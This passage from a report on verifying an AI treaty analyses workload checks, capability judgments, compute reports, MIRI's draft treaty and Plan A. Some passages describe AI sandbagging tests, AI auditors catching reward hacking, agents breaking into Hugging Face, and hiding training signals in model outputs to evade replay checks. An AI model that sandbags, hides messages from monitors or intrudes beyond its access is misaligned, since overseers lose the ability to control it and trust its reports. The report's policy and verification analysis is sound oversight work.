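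Some specialists think each proof has to cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation, which could multiply the computation needed by another factor of 10,000. Publishing hashes of the intermediate results might avoid this by allowing each step to be proved separately. The proof software also has to be correct, because errors in earlier proof systems have let people prove false statements undetected.

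Researchers are looking for ways to reduce the computation that proofs require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that a model's weights stay the same from one inference request to the next, which proof systems can exploit. Proofs of full training can't use this because the weights change at every step. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) nevertheless argue that proofs could work for frontier training, and they aim for an overhead below 10 percent. The earlier systems they describe covered only inference or light fine-tuning, for models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

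Cankaya's draft keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, to replace the isolated evaluation facility if the proofs mature. Cankaya has since written that they might be usable sooner than the draft suggested.

### What the verifier has to understand

Replay is a workload check in which the verifier reruns the inspected party's program, so it needs no AI model of its own. A computer can compare the outputs millions of times a day without expert help, but deciding what the program is for takes expertise.

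Checking declared work is difficult if operators may run any code they like. According to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no method can correctly sort all possible programs by what they do. A developer could also disguise training code as something else. A treaty can avoid the problem by allowing only code and weights on an approved list. Machine-learning experts would examine each program once, before it went on the list, and later checks would only have to confirm that the operator had used it. Experts would also need to set the size limits from Reuter and colleagues and revise them as training methods change.

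If a model has to be safe to get on an approved list, someone still has to judge what it can do. Cankaya also wants to catch operators who use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. Replay can confirm what the user asked and what the model answered, but someone has to decide whether the exchange was fraudulent.

### Verify only inference, or training too?

Replay is easier for inference than for training because the weights stay fixed and each answer is a small, separate piece of work. The AI Futures Project's Plan A therefore proposes to start with inference-only verification, which would establish that monitored chips only run permitted models. Amodo Design has been developing such checks. They would suit a treaty that halted training but let people keep using existing models.

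Inference-only verification only needs to slow secret training on monitored chips until they contribute about as much as the hidden chips, because further slowing would achieve little. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that only 0.1 percent of the world's computing power would escape monitoring, in which case a thousandfold slowdown would be enough. The group also estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of chips. If the other 1.5 percent were hidden, a slowdown of about 66 times would be enough.

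Reinforcement learning could make even that difficult. A developer could secretly load updated weights onto monitored chips, use them to generate attempts at a task and hide the attempts in ordinary answers. A small undeclared cluster could then train on those attempts. To prevent this, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, replay would have to reduce the capacity for such hidden messages to below 0.01 percent. Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes could also work, but Amodo Design's method is still much too slow for that. The post's guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around either measure, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

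In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not object to work on it. The alternative, training verification, would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP. Lui considers this arguably harder technically, but it would allow some training to continue.

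The four treaty proposals with specific thresholds support Lui's warning, since each permits some training below its limit. An inference-only check would treat every permitted run as a violation. States could confine permitted training to a few sites with resident inspectors, but without a way to verify training elsewhere, they might have to choose between a complete halt and a cap they cannot check.

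Training verification is also more intrusive, because the inspected party has to expose its training data and methods to some form of checking, and these may be secrets it would never show a rival. A government that refused that access might still accept checks on inference. Inference-only verification is therefore the more realistic starting point, provided that work on training checks begins before a treaty is in place.

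Plan A calls for verified training at a later stage, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to invest in it now. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. To check the research figures, auditors would have to identify training and experiments as well as inference. Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development, other than switching the chips off, needs such reports.

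None of these methods is ready to hold a powerful state to a treaty. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Better replay tools would let the data centers restart.

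## Which obligations need a judgment about a model or about research?

Replay can confirm that a data center ran only approved models, but deciding which models to approve requires a judgment about their capabilities. Several other obligations people want in an AI treaty also need a capability judgment: bans on models with a dangerous ability, mandatory safety evaluations, risk-based approval, and limits on research that improves AI.

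### What would a finding rest on?

Suppose a treaty bans any model that can break into a power grid's control system without human help. This ban sets a capability threshold, a level of ability above which a rule applies. Inspectors can't let the model attack a real grid, so they would build a simulated one and agree on what counts as success. Their finding would depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real grid, so two states could agree that a model broke into the simulated grid and still disagree about whether it violated the treaty.

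If a treaty requires safety evaluations, inspectors need more than a record that the operator ran them. They also need to know that the operator tested the right model, that neither side could steal or alter anything during the test, and that the test works. Scher and Thiergart think technology can help with the first two. The operator would run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and show that the weights being tested match the ones it deploys. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most recent chips already support a version of this in which the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and each learns only the result. The Board doubts that this setup would keep out every government's hackers. Secure hardware also does not solve the scientific problem of whether the test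 works, and Scher and Thiergart warn that this may leave many important properties of a model impossible to verify.

A treaty could also let a state train a more capable model once the other parties accept its safety case, a structured argument that the model will not cause serious harm. Those parties would have to forecast what the model might do and how well its safeguards would hold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes approval based on risk as ideal if governments do it well. Developers would then have a reason to choose safer methods, even ones that are ten times less efficient. But the paper also calls risk assessment subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it. Inspectors could check some of the promises in a safety case without judging the model. For instance, they could use replay to confirm that a monitoring program ran on every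 conversation, if they knew about every copy of the model.

Checking a limit on research would require judging what the research is for and what it could lead to. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed a threshold would have a reason to move resources from that research to safety work or to serving customers. IFP leaves open whether to define the risky research by its speed or by the abilities it develops, and says the risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

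The wording of a research limit can determine whether checking it requires a judgment about a model. Under a six-month "deployment lag", a rule described in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), developers could use only models at least six months old for AI research. Inspectors could enforce this with a workload check, by recording a hash of each model when its training ends and later checking which models the researchers used. Another version of the rule allows newer models if they are no more capable than the ones the developer had six months earlier, which requires someone to compare the models' abilities.

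### Why a failed test proves little

If a model breaks into the simulated grid, inspectors know that it can, but they learn much less from a failure, which has several possible explanations.

Inspectors may miss a forbidden ability if the model succeeds only occasionally. If it completes a forbidden task once in every 200 attempts on average, inspectors who try 100 times have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no success, while a user who tries 1,000 times has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one.

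The tester may also have failed to draw the ability out. Models often do better with carefully written instructions, extra software tools or more computing time. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reported in November that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on FrontierML, a test from Induction Labs, when they had more compute and data. The same model could therefore be below a treaty's threshold when inspectors test it with few resources and above it when its owner uses more. Negotiators could fix the resources used in testing, but they could not stop a government from later using more.

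Finally, the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to do so, and this is hard to recognize afterward. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarizes a study in which AI models read logs of other AI models' work and detected sandbagging in 71 to 81 percent of cases. All of these cases were synthetic, and a government that wanted its model to pass inspection would work hard to make the failures look natural.

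Tests are therefore much better at proving that a model violates a capability threshold than at proving that it complies. A treaty could avoid some disputes by banning any model that scores above, say, 50 percent on a named test. Inspectors would then only have to run the test on the right model and read the score. But whoever wrote the test would first have to judge which tasks matter and what score is dangerous, and would have to revise that judgment as models changed.

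States would also have to decide whether to publish the test. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's center for AI testing, argues for a public set of tests. Taylor points out that people trust the algorithms protecting federal computer systems partly because those algorithms are public. The comparison is weaker for a treaty, because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to get them wrong, while someone who knows how a cipher works still needs the key to decrypt messages.

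Evaluators can disagree about whether AI progress is speeding up, as well as about a single model. In 2026 Anthropic's own testing suggested that improvement had sped up with its recent Mythos models, according to IFP, while Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speedup as of August. If a treaty had restricted AI research whenever progress accelerated, the restriction would have applied by Anthropic's measure but not by Epoch AI's.

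### Sorting research by its purpose

A treaty could limit research without testing any models by limiting the compute used for it. The compute allocation reports that Lifland proposed in November 2026 would supply the figures. Auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see went where the company said it did, and that the company has no other compute. Some plans to slow AI development would also require measuring what models can do, for example if a limit applies only above a capability threshold.

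A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company could produce a report. The company logs every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the chip type and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code, the data and the identity of any AI agent that started the job. For inference, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

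The company next converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into "capabilities" and other work, using "AI classification and manual human classification". Capabilities work is anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. It includes experiments with better algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and the internal inference that supports all of these. The company might publish its totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then check them.

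Larsen and Dean posted the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog with two imaginary example reports, one from a company under no limit and one from a company that has moved compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | No limit | With a limit | What the auditor has to establish | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% | The chips are off or unused | Measurement check |
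| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | The jobs answer outside users, and nobody trains on the output | Workload check |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% | The jobs only monitor other jobs | Workload check |
| Other research, such as safety work | 4% | 11% | The research does little to make AI more capable | Capability judgment |
| Capabilities work, including customer output used for training | 66% | 20% | Nothing is missing from this total | All three |

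A cap on capabilities work therefore involves all three groups. Inspectors can count total GPU-hours with compute accounting, and workload checks can help distinguish serving customers from training. Neither method can show whether a research project makes AI more capable. For example, a project that teaches a model to notice its own mistakes might make it safer but could also make it a better programmer.

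Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with compute that the report puts in another category. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a more detailed definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want experts to agree on how the definition classifies a project even when they disagree about whether the project will improve AI. How it classifies small jobs hardly matters. When in doubt, a project counts as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting a powerful one.

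They also point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade. They decided against this mainly so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and on giving outsiders access to their models. They would consider dropping the exemptions for safety research and product development if those prove too hard to judge.

Dropping both exemptions would replace most of the judgment with a workload check, but it could allow more capabilities work or discourage safety work. In the second imaginary report, capabilities work takes 20 percent of compute and other research takes 11 percent. A treaty could cap all research at 31 percent regardless of purpose, but a developer could then use all of it for capabilities work, about one and a half times as much as before. If the cap were 20 percent, any compute used for safety work would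 reduce the amount available for capabilities work, so developers might do very little safety work.

### How large is the error?

Dean and Larsen do not trust their basic method to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong reason to evade a limit on capabilities work. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant adversarial pressure. The estimate is based on argument rather than a trial audit, and they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

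Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the limit. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities work at 15 percent of a company's compute. If the error is a share of all compute, a company that reports 15 percent might be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would still be less than a third of the 66 percent in their first imaginary report, so the cap would have slowed the company considerably. By their rough estimate, a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They hope governments would use that year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

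The same error would be far too large for checking compliance with MIRI's training limit, which is less than 1 percent of a year's computing at a site with 10,000 H100s. Allocation reports can help slow research across a whole company, but they cannot rule out a single forbidden training run.

Dean and Larsen worry most that a company could do research on outside compute that its report does not cover, or mislabel capabilities work as something else. They note that either can happen without anyone deliberately lying, since staff under a limit will tend to describe their projects in whatever way lets them continue. They want the reports to go into financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties, so that chief executives and boards have a reason to check the figures themselves. A government breaking a treaty would not fear its own regulators, so the 6 percent estimate is probably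 too optimistic about what inspectors could achieve against a state.

Anthropic has already published a rough allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company attributed about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development to safety work during one week. This figure shows how small the exempt category can be. It is unrelated to Dean and Larsen's error estimate of 6 percent of all compute. In their first imaginary report, other research makes up 4 percent of all compute, so an error that large would exceed the entire category.

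### Can human experts make these judgments?

People with enough access can reach findings that counting chips could not support. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the difference.

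Such a finding can also be uncertain. In this assessment, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. With similar redactions in a treaty, the other side would have to accept the inspectors' conclusion without seeing most of the reasons for it.

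Closer and longer access might reduce the uncertainty. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Taylor also wants evaluators inside AI companies and compares their work to quality control in a chip factory. Measuring a wafer after each step shows where the process went wrong in time to fix it, while testing the finished wafer shows only that it failed. Evaluators inside a company could likewise ask about a research project when it begins. An engineer who helped plan a project usually knows its purpose, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including claims about how a developer works.

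### Has the work outgrown human reviewers?

The opposing view is that AI agents now produce too much work for people to review, and that some of it is too subtle for people to understand. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. METR used AI to read them, which cost roughly $400,000, and its investigators were still unsure whether the AI's account was accurate.

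They needed help because there was so much to read. If each transcript had one million tokens, the whole set would contain nearly a billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read it. A government could hire 400 people to read the whole set in a month, but it could not do that for every day's work at every AI company.

However, inspectors looking for misuse of compute can read a sample instead of everything. Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. Reports every two weeks would give about 780 descriptions a year. If only 1 percent of the compute outside the capabilities category were mislabeled, a year's sample would almost certainly include some of it. Large projects are also more likely to be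 chosen, which suits a treaty aimed mainly at large uses of compute. The amount of material is a much bigger obstacle when inspectors have to reconstruct a particular event, as METR did.

Subtle mislabeling is harder to catch. If reviewers recognized only one in ten of the mislabeled projects they read about, their chance of catching at least one in a year would fall to about 54 percent. AI may also be starting to do research that human experts would not have thought of. IFP cites an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Interviews will be less useful if employees do not know why an agent ran an experiment. That problem is still limited, at least at Anthropic, where AI-driven research used about 12 percent of research compute in the week that EconoTimes described.

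People still need to check AI reviewers' work. In the study that OpenTools summarizes, the best result was for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. An AI auditor caught about 98 percent of these cases. But about three out of five flags in the study were false alarms, so someone would have to sort them from the real catches.

An experiment could show whether these judgments require frontier AI. Researchers could take a company's real research logs and add projects whose purpose they know, including some that a skilled team has tried to disguise. One group of experts would review the logs without AI, a second would use a model that is a year or two old, and a third would use the best model available. All three groups could question the staff. If the first group found nearly all the disguised projects in its sample, human experts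 would be enough. If only the groups with AI did well, and the older model worked as well as the best one, inspectors would need AI but not frontier AI. If the third group did clearly better than the other two, checking the obligation would require frontier AI.

For capability thresholds, researchers could compare what human testers get a model to do with what AI-run testing later gets the same model to do. If AI-run testing regularly found dangerous abilities that human testers had missed, human testers could not be relied on to certify that a model was below the threshold. Either experiment would need repeating because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

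## How do the clauses of a full draft treaty sort?

A real treaty would combine all three kinds of check. The most detailed example for AI is the draft that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until it can be built safely.

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, keep the chip register and adjust the numerical limits, but either council member could veto its decisions. Four of the draft's 15 articles deal with definitions, institutions, disputes and amendments. The table sorts the duties in the other eleven.

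| Article | Duty | Finding the verifier must reach | Group | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Do nothing that materially advances toward superintelligence | What an activity could lead to | Capability judgment | Nobody can test for superintelligence in advance |
| IV | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | No run on any chips passed the limit | Workload check | Large sites can pass the limit within hours |
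| IV | No post-training above 10^23 FLOP | How much compute went into changing an existing model | Workload check | A series of small runs |
| IV | Report training above 10^22 FLOP and use only approved methods | The code and data match the report | Workload check | Unreported or disguised runs |
| IV | Pause runs that show worrying abilities; exempt only safe activities | What a model can do | Capability judgment | Tests that miss an ability |
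| V | Keep all clusters larger than 16 H100s in declared sites | How many chips there are, and where | Measurement check | Clusters of fewer than about 100 chips |
| VI | Track new chips from factory to data center | Every chip made has reached a declared site | Measurement check | Access to every factory |
| VII | Use chips only for permitted work | What the chips are doing | Workload check | Military sites with lighter inspection |
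| VIII | No research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification | What a project could lead to | Capability judgment | Small teams with ordinary computers |
| IX | Keep track of researchers and punish forbidden work | Who works where, and on what | Measurement check and capability judgment | Researchers who work in secret |
| X | Admit inspectors to suspected sites within 24 hours | Whether the building contains undeclared chips | Measurement check | The United States or China can veto a visit |
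| XII | Use force only on credible evidence of a superintelligence project | What the project is for, and how far along it is | Capability judgment | One country can decide alone |
| XIII | Submit permitted models for testing on request | What each model can do | Capability judgment | Models that hide their abilities |
| XV | Before leaving the treaty, give up or disable all large clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing remains in the country | Measurement check | A state that refuses to cooperate once it has decided to leave |

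Four of these 14 duties need only measurement checks, four need workload checks and five need capability judgments. The remaining duty, in Article IX, needs a measurement check for researchers' jobs and a capability judgment for their work. The totals depend on how the articles are divided, and some duties matter more than others. For example, if inspectors can't find the chips under Articles V and VI, they can't check what the chips are doing under Article VII.

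Even duties that can be checked by counting can take years to verify. Article V gives states 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared site, but according to an appendix to the same draft, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s is expected to take two years. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 117 days, so a cluster just under that size could break the training ban several times before anyone found it.

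### Who wins a disagreement?

Article I would be unworkable if inspectors had to recognize superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that. Article II therefore lets the other parties assume that a developer was trying to build superintelligence if it breaks Article IV's training limits without permission. Inspectors then only have to show that the training run was too large, so measuring compute replaces most of the judgment about capability.

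Other clauses in the draft stop an activity when there is doubt about it. A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can block it. The draft also requires chips that nobody can verify to be shut down.

Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The other country could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort under Article XII, with sabotage or a military strike, but it would be acting on intelligence that no inspector had confirmed. Letting each country order a few visits a year without the other's consent would remove this weakness.

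The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, far more than the three or seven that negotiators discussed in 1963. But if a satellite search found 1,000 suspicious buildings in one country, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all, so they would have to rule out most of them by other means first.

### What may the chips do?

Article VII is hard to sort because it lists many possible methods, from cameras and power meters to rerunning declared work. Its purpose is to confirm that nobody is using the chips for prohibited activities, mainly large-scale training, so it is usually a workload check.

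The technical body can make the check simpler by limiting how fast chips exchange data, how fast they calculate or which number formats they use. Inspectors then only have to confirm that the limit is in place, which is a measurement check. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that slow links separate training from inference, which earlier work had shown only by calculation. Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits the links of individual server trays. Training methods that need little communication would weaken limits on links, so this measurement check depends on a capability judgment under Article VIII, which bans research on methods that would let developers train outside monitored sites.

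Article VII also lets the technical body inspect sensitive sites, such as military data centers, less intrusively. This might make the treaty acceptable to generals and intelligence agencies, but a government planning a secret project would probably choose such a site. Scher and colleagues would still require proof that no dangerous AI work takes place there, and they acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the treaty look unfair.

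Existing models pose a bigger difficulty. The draft lets operators keep running them because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that they were probably not capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. The researchers consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an old one isn't doing dangerous work. They write that if existing models could largely automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures.

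METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this situation is now much closer. If a treaty let everyone run the models of late 2026, a data center could pass every test for training while its models designed better training methods. Inspectors would have to judge whether that work was forbidden research. Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by approving only models released before a certain date. Inspectors would then check which model was running, but people would lose tools they already use.

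### The post-training cap and the exemptions

To enforce the limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, inspectors need to know where a model came from as well as how much compute was used. Under the draft, any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP may therefore be legal if it starts from random weights and illegal if it starts from a pre-treaty model. The chips do much the same work in both cases, so inspectors have to examine the starting weights.

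Limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s also protects the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP less well than it protects the main training limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, such a cluster could reach the cap in about ten weeks, a tenth of the time it would need to reach the main limit. The draft applies the cap to each post-training run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore exceed 10^23 FLOP in total with twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each too small to need reporting. A cumulative cap for each model would forbid this, but inspectors would seldom see such small runs.

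The draft also allows exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. An exempt training run may even exceed 10^24 FLOP if the technical body supervises it. Once the body has approved a run, inspectors can compare the code and data with the application. But to decide whether to approve it, the body has to judge what the model could do, because a large model trained on medical records and textbooks might also become good at other things. Each exemption would probably lead to applications for similar ones.

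Article XIII uses capability judgments more cautiously than Article IV, which lets the technical body halt a training run because of worrying abilities. Under Article XIII, the body can test models trained within the limits, mainly to learn whether the limits are still low enough. This is a sensible use of an uncertain science, because a disagreement between evaluators about a model affects where next year's limit is set, and inspectors can keep enforcing the current one.

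### Limits on research

Article VIII covers four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training outside monitored sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The wording leaves a lot to interpretation. For instance, training research falls under the ban if it would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. A division of the technical body would decide which projects qualify, and whether to prohibit them or only monitor them.

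Limits on chips are easier to check than limits on algorithms. Inspectors may not see engineers designing a better chip, but a factory has to make the chip before it can be used on a large scale. Inspectors can then measure the finished chip's speed and power consumption. A better algorithm may need no factory and can fit in a short document.

For algorithms, Article IX relies on watching people. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the papers or announcements for six leading models, got 2,708, and estimated that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers in total. Interviewing each of those 5,000 for two hours a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time interviewers. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take about 80 interviewers. Preparation and translation would multiply these numbers, but a large state could still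 afford the staff.

The interviews would be most useful for finding organized projects. A change of employer is easy to record, and a hundred specialists who leave for an unnamed government office would attract attention. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice. Inspectors also read the code for approved training runs, and an unfamiliar method in it would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

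### Would the scheme be sufficient?

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states had adopted it when it was written, in late 2025. The agreement depends on AI development continuing to need large numbers of specialized chips, and on existing models not being dangerous to run. It also requires physical access to data centers, because Scher and colleagues expect good remote mechanisms to take another two to five years.

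The agreement would have to reach every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. They also say it is hard to predict how well the treaty would prevent secret government projects. Their claim is therefore about the treaty as a whole, including the research ban, and does not mean that inspectors could verify every clause with confidence.

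The condition about existing models looks much weaker at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier, but political interest has grown. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

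The draft includes a possible path in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced that month resemble these first steps. Confidential exchanges about data center locations and capacities would come next, along with advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would follow only after both sides had tested ways to check them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of AI risks.

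### Plan A and its rising ceiling

Under MIRI's draft, AI capabilities would stay roughly where they are, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends letting them keep rising under joint control. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They first gather almost all AI chips in data centers that both can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's contributors, companies train stronger models in these data centers from the early 2030s, below a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and spend around ten years using those models to work on AI safety and other problems.

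| Duty in Plan A | Finding the verifier must reach | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Send new chips only to licensed buyers | Every new chip has reached an approved site | Measurement check |
| Move existing chips to jointly audited data centers | No large stock is missing | Measurement check |
| Do only permitted work there | What the chips are doing | Workload check |
| Publish all AI research | The published methods match the code that companies run | Workload check |
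| Keep models below the shared ceiling | How capable each model is | Capability judgment |
| Keep advanced models from escaping or doing harm | Whether the safeguards would hold | Capability judgment |

The chip duties are much like those in MIRI's draft. According to *Introducing Plan A*, equipment to monitor the data centers could be ready in one to two years. But the team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan and remain substantially uncertain about them, according to the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*.

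Staying under the capability ceiling is the hardest duty in Plan A to verify. Each time the two countries raise the ceiling, they have to agree on how capable their models are, and a country that wants to get ahead has a reason to make its models look weak. Plan A uses capability measurements to determine whether a party is complying, whereas MIRI's draft uses them mostly to adjust numerical limits.

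One of Plan A's central safeguards would also need advanced AI. Models from other companies and countries would monitor everything the advanced models do and flag anything suspicious to people. Human inspectors could confirm that the monitoring models were running, but they could not do the monitoring themselves at that scale.

### Each permission makes checking harder

What inspectors must check at a data center with 10,000 H100s depends on what the treaty allows it to do. If it must be off, they can read a power meter and check the seals. If it may run approved models, someone has to examine the software, and inspectors need a way to confirm that the operator uses nothing else. If it may also train models up to 10^24 FLOP, they have to account for nearly every chip-hour. If it may train any model below a capability ceiling, they have to judge each model. If it may do research for approved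 purposes, they have to judge the research too.

Each permission also gives states a reason to join. This is deliberate in MIRI's draft, under which only members may own large clusters and buy new chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because they think inspectors can monitor working chips well enough for people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

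The argument for permitting more is that the treaty could last longer. *Introducing Plan A* says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses, and notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A shutdown that is easy to verify doesn't help much if a government abandons it. But Plan A's evidence comes from arms control in general and does not show that a treaty with a rising ceiling would last longer. Frequent disputes over the ceiling could also make an agreement collapse.

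*AI 2040* also outlines Plan S, a stricter option that would shut down AI development for much longer. Replying to a reader, an author from the AI Futures Project called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". In the same discussion, another participant suggested tightly limiting the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Inspectors could verify this limit mostly by counting chips, but the approach would depend on chips remaining scarce and necessary.

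### Critics of Plan A

In that discussion, one reader criticized the duty to publish research, arguing that published ideas might let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for sharing them. MIRI's draft likewise bans publishing or teaching prohibited research. A Plan A author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases, but was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit the harm. Another commenter pointed out that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

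Publishing methods helps with checking, because outside experts can compare them with what inspectors find. But it can't prove that a company has published everything. A ban is even harder to check, because people who break it will try to leave no written record.

Critics also object that Plan A verifies hardware but not people's conduct. An official must decide whether missing compute is a bookkeeping error or a secret project, and a regulator must decide whether a safety case is sound. Officials under pressure may explain away a warning, and the plan's own failure scenarios include overly deferential regulators and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed. The critics want decision-makers to commit in advance to a standard of conduct that includes telling the truth and correcting mistakes.

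Plan A relies on incentives instead. Under what *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction", each country could destroy the other's most important data centers, so a country that cheated openly would lose the advantage it hoped to gain. That could deter a deliberate breach, but it would not make officials read ambiguous evidence honestly. A promise to be honest wouldn't either, because nobody can verify it. Treaty drafters could do more by deciding beforehand what happens after a given result, such as how many missing chips trigger a full count. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a safety case.

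In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal website Just Security in November, Martin and Kelly (2026) propose another way to regulate conduct. They argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. How easily outsiders can do this depends on what the rule requires. Auditors can confirm from the dates alone that a company got an outside review before it released a model, but if the rule says the review must show the model to be safe, they also have to judge the model's capabilities.

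## How long do these checks last as training needs less compute?

Most duties that inspectors can check by counting depend on a number in the treaty, such as 16 chips or 10^24 FLOP. The number is a proxy for an AI ability that negotiators fear. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less training compute, so a limit that rules out dangerous models when states sign may allow them a few years later. Inspectors could then count correctly and find every state in compliance, even if some states were training dangerous models.

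### Where the savings come from

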